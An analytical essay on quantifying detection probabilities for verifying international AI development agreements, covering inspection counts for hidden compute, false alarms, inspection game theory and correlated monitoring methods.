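*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates how many inspections are needed to meet the goal of a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a secret training network in the United States within two years. It assumes that a private but well-funded group splits its training among sites of 16 H100-equivalents each, the largest cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered.

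Each site draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, about as much as 20 American households. A site on its own meter would stand out, because few businesses use the same amount of power day and night. The cheater therefore hides each site behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power, and inspectors have to visit a sample of such businesses.

| Secret training run | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of detection |
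|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 267 |

Larger runs take fewer inspections to detect because the cheater needs more sites and inspectors only have to find one. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could manage even the highest figure. Raising the detection probability to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many inspections, and lowering it to 90% saves about a fifth. A government could decide that 99% isn't worth nearly 10,000 extra inspections a year. If a proposal specified only "high confidence", the government couldn't work out whether it needed 267 inspections or 24,000.

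The two-year limit has a derivation too. A very long training run is pointless, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. Parshall assumes that under a strict agreement hardware would improve by 6% a year, algorithms by 50% and spending by 3%, which gives

longest worthwhile run = 1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years

Figures also let governments compare ways of cheating. On generous assumptions, Parshall calculates that one site with 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. The site would draw about 32 megawatts, and only around fifty industrial sites in the country use enough power to mask that, so inspectors could visit them all.

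Readers can challenge these results because the assumptions are explicit. For example, Parshall assumes that inspectors who enter a building always find the chips. A critic who thinks they would miss them half the time can double the number of inspections. Parshall also excludes sites that generate their own power, which a critic might consider a much bigger gap.

### False precision

A rough guess looks more reliable when it is stated as a percentage. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, gives a reason to take this seriously. The IAEA apparently met its formal goals for timely detection in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya while all four were engaged in illegal nuclear activities. It detected the violation only in North Korea, so anyone who treated those goals as a measure of safety would have been badly misled.

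However, the mistake there would have been to apply goals for declared material to a whole country. A proposal can reduce that risk by stating what its figure covers and whether it comes from a test, a formula or a guess, and it can give a range. If the evidence on whistleblowers supports only a range of 5% to 70%, a government that sees the range will know not to rely on whistleblowers. Readers may still remember only one end of the range, as happened with the AI Futures Project's estimate, so the objection is stronger against judgements than against sampling calculations.

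Borrowed figures can also be falsely precise. Panda and McKeon (2026) observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people writing about AI often draw on two kinds of nuclear verification without distinguishing them. In the first, IAEA inspectors check that a country's civil nuclear programme really is civil. In the second, arms control, rival states check each other under rules negotiated for a particular treaty. The 90% figure that Baker applied to AI chips comes from IAEA practice, but an agreement between the United States and China would have more in common with arms control. This difference is a reason to derive a new figure for such an agreement rather than omit one.

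### A target for cheats

A state planning a violation could use published detection probabilities to choose its method. If inspectors were expected to catch 95% of violations on declared chips but only 40% on hidden ones, the state would know to use hidden chips. It could also keep the violation slightly smaller than the size specified in the detection goal.

Game theory offers a partial answer. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) studies an inspector who cannot inspect every period in which the other party could cheat. The inspector does better by openly committing to a random schedule, in which both sides know the odds of an inspection but not its date.

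Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods. Suppose also that a cheat loses as much when caught as it gains when it succeeds, and that the inspector considers a caught violation half as bad as an undetected one. The inspector should then inspect in the first period with probability one third, and otherwise save the inspection for the second.

- Without a public commitment, the other party cheats in the first period two times out of three. The inspector's expected loss is two thirds of the harm from one undetected violation.
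- With a public commitment, the other party complies as long as an inspection remains. It cheats only if the inspection falls in the first period, which leaves the second unguarded. The expected loss falls to one third.

In von Stengel's model, the inspector always catches a violation that happens during an inspection. *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) allows for inspections that miss violations and finds that announcing the inspector's strategy in advance can still induce compliance.

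But the announced probability has to be high enough to deter cheating. In the two-period example, if the inspector commits to a probability below one third, the other party will certainly cheat in the first period. A government with weak monitoring may therefore do better not to disclose that weakness. Independent researchers have less reason for secrecy, since they work from public information that a capable state could analyse itself. Dean and Larsen publish their 6% margin of error alongside a supplement on attacks and loopholes in their method.

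### Ammunition for opponents

Opponents of an agreement could quote a 40% detection probability as a 60% chance of getting away with cheating. Daley expects some objections to a compute threshold to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", meaning demands that nobody could satisfy.

These opponents would still have arguments if the figure were withheld, as the test ban debates showed. Publishing it at least lets readers compare an agreement with having none. If intelligence services alone had a 10% chance of finding a secret project, an agreement that raised the chance to 40% would be a large improvement, though detection would still be far from certain.

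Roberts makes a related argument about the IAEA. Agencies resist publishing performance data because results are hard to measure and the press may use them to assign blame. But an agency that falls short of a public goal can cite the shortfall when asking for more money or arguing that governments expect too much of it.

Stating a detection probability would not persuade someone who considers any remaining risk unacceptable. Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, and that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. If the main obstacles for AI are also political, a good figure will help supporters make their case but may not win the argument.

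### Figures that harden

The IAEA still uses the goals it accepted as provisional in the 1970s. A similar delay in revising numbers would matter more for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. At that rate, a hidden data centre that needs 10 megawatts today would need only about 2.4 megawatts in three years to do the same work. A detection probability set today, based on satellite images or electricity use, could be far too high by then.

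Authors can make revision easier by publishing the calculation along with the result. Anyone who disagrees with Parshall's growth rates, for instance, can enter different ones and get a new time limit. An agreement could also give each figure an expiry date, after which the parties would have to renew or replace it. But a party that had tired of inspections could obstruct the renewal.

### Conditional figures and secret methods

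Proposals can give a separate detection probability for each threat model instead of a single headline number. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (2016) does this for a uranium enrichment plant, calculating a probability for each combination of inspection plan and cheating method. Its model then searches for a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

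An AI version could give one detection probability for a government that builds a secret data centre and another for a company that misuses a declared one. Governments that disagreed about which case was more likely could still use the same figures.

Daley proposes ways to produce figures that rivals would believe. The parties would agree on the threat models before any tests, so that neither could dismiss a good result afterwards by imagining a more skilful cheater. Independent teams would repeat the tests. The testers would disclose their funding and publish confidence intervals, which show how much chance could have affected a result. If inspectors found 8 of 20 disguised sites, the detection rate would be 40%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 64%. If they found 80 of 200, the interval would run from about 33% to 47%.

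Some tests would be too sensitive to publish in full, so Daley suggests a panel whose members either have security clearance or are trusted by both sides. The panel would keep the methods secret and publish its conclusions with their uncertainty ranges. Governments could then see how well monitoring works without cheats learning how to evade it.

Daley also wants tests of what monitoring reveals beyond compliance, and tested evidence behind any new demand for access. He recommends short cycles of testing that the parties can revise, because the seismologists' two decades of preparation would be far too long for AI. The testing might start with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

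Outsiders would have to trust the panel's figure without being able to check it, which gives up some of the benefit of publishing it. Daley concedes that the arrangement fails if the parties don't trust the panel. There are people who might serve on one. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, explores what the two countries could verify together. But sharing secret test results is much harder than writing a paper together.

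### A complete detection goal

The values below are invented to show what a complete goal could look like.

| Element | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Violation | A party uses 10,000 H100-equivalents for prohibited training |
| Time limit | Six months from the start of training |
| Detection probability | 95% if the chips are declared, 40% if they are hidden |
| False alarms | At most 0.1 per party per year, counted after follow-up inspections |
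| Assumed cheater | A government that wants to avoid detection, began hiding chips a year before the agreement and can order utilities to falsify records |

The six-month time limit suits a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. At half their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly eight months to reach it, so the alarm would come before the run finished. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same chips would finish in 23 days, so the limit would be useless.

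Under the false alarm limit, an honest party would face one false accusation every ten years on average. Suppose each party had a 10% chance of starting a hidden project in any six months. Monitoring would then produce 0.04 genuine alarms and 0.05 false ones per party every six months, so a little under half of all alarms would be genuine. If the limit were one false alarm a year, about 7% of alarms would be genuine.

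Hidden compute gets the lower detection probability because inspectors have to find it first. Lifland (2026) similarly writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that one way to evade almost any limit on the inputs to AI research is to do the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

A cheater who could choose would therefore use hidden chips and face about a 40% chance of detection over six months, however good the monitoring of declared chips. If the secret project took two years and each six-month period carried an independent 40% chance of detection, the total would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. But a hiding place that works for the first six months will probably keep working, in which case the total could stay close to 40%.

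### When methods fail together

The same problem arises when inspectors use several methods at once. Suppose three methods each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance is still only 50%.

Real methods probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of cases in which a common factor makes all the methods succeed or fail together, and suppose that they are independent in the rest. With n methods at 50% each,

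detection probability = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

| Share of cases with a common factor | Three methods | Six methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 25% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

If methods share a common factor in even a quarter of cases, adding more methods cannot raise the detection probability above 87.5%. The number of layers in a proposal is therefore not enough to justify confidence.

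Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but some share obvious weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on what the cheater's staff reveal. A government that staffed its project with a few loyal people would weaken both, and probably make it harder for foreign spies to recruit an informant. Koopmanschap and Barten found that small sites weaken both satellite searches and electricity monitoring.

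Methods can also catch more violations together than they would if they were independent, if avoiding one exposes the cheater to another. Two methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch all of them if each caught exactly the ones the other missed. A cheater who splits a run of 10²⁷ FLOP among sites of 16 chips can avoid detection by satellite, but needs so many sites that, by Parshall's estimate, 267 inspections a year would probably find at least one.

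Testers could find out how methods combine by trying all of them on the same disguised sites. If three methods each found 10 of the 20 sites, together they could have found anywhere from 10 to 20, so the testers would need to publish the combined total as well as the three separate scores.
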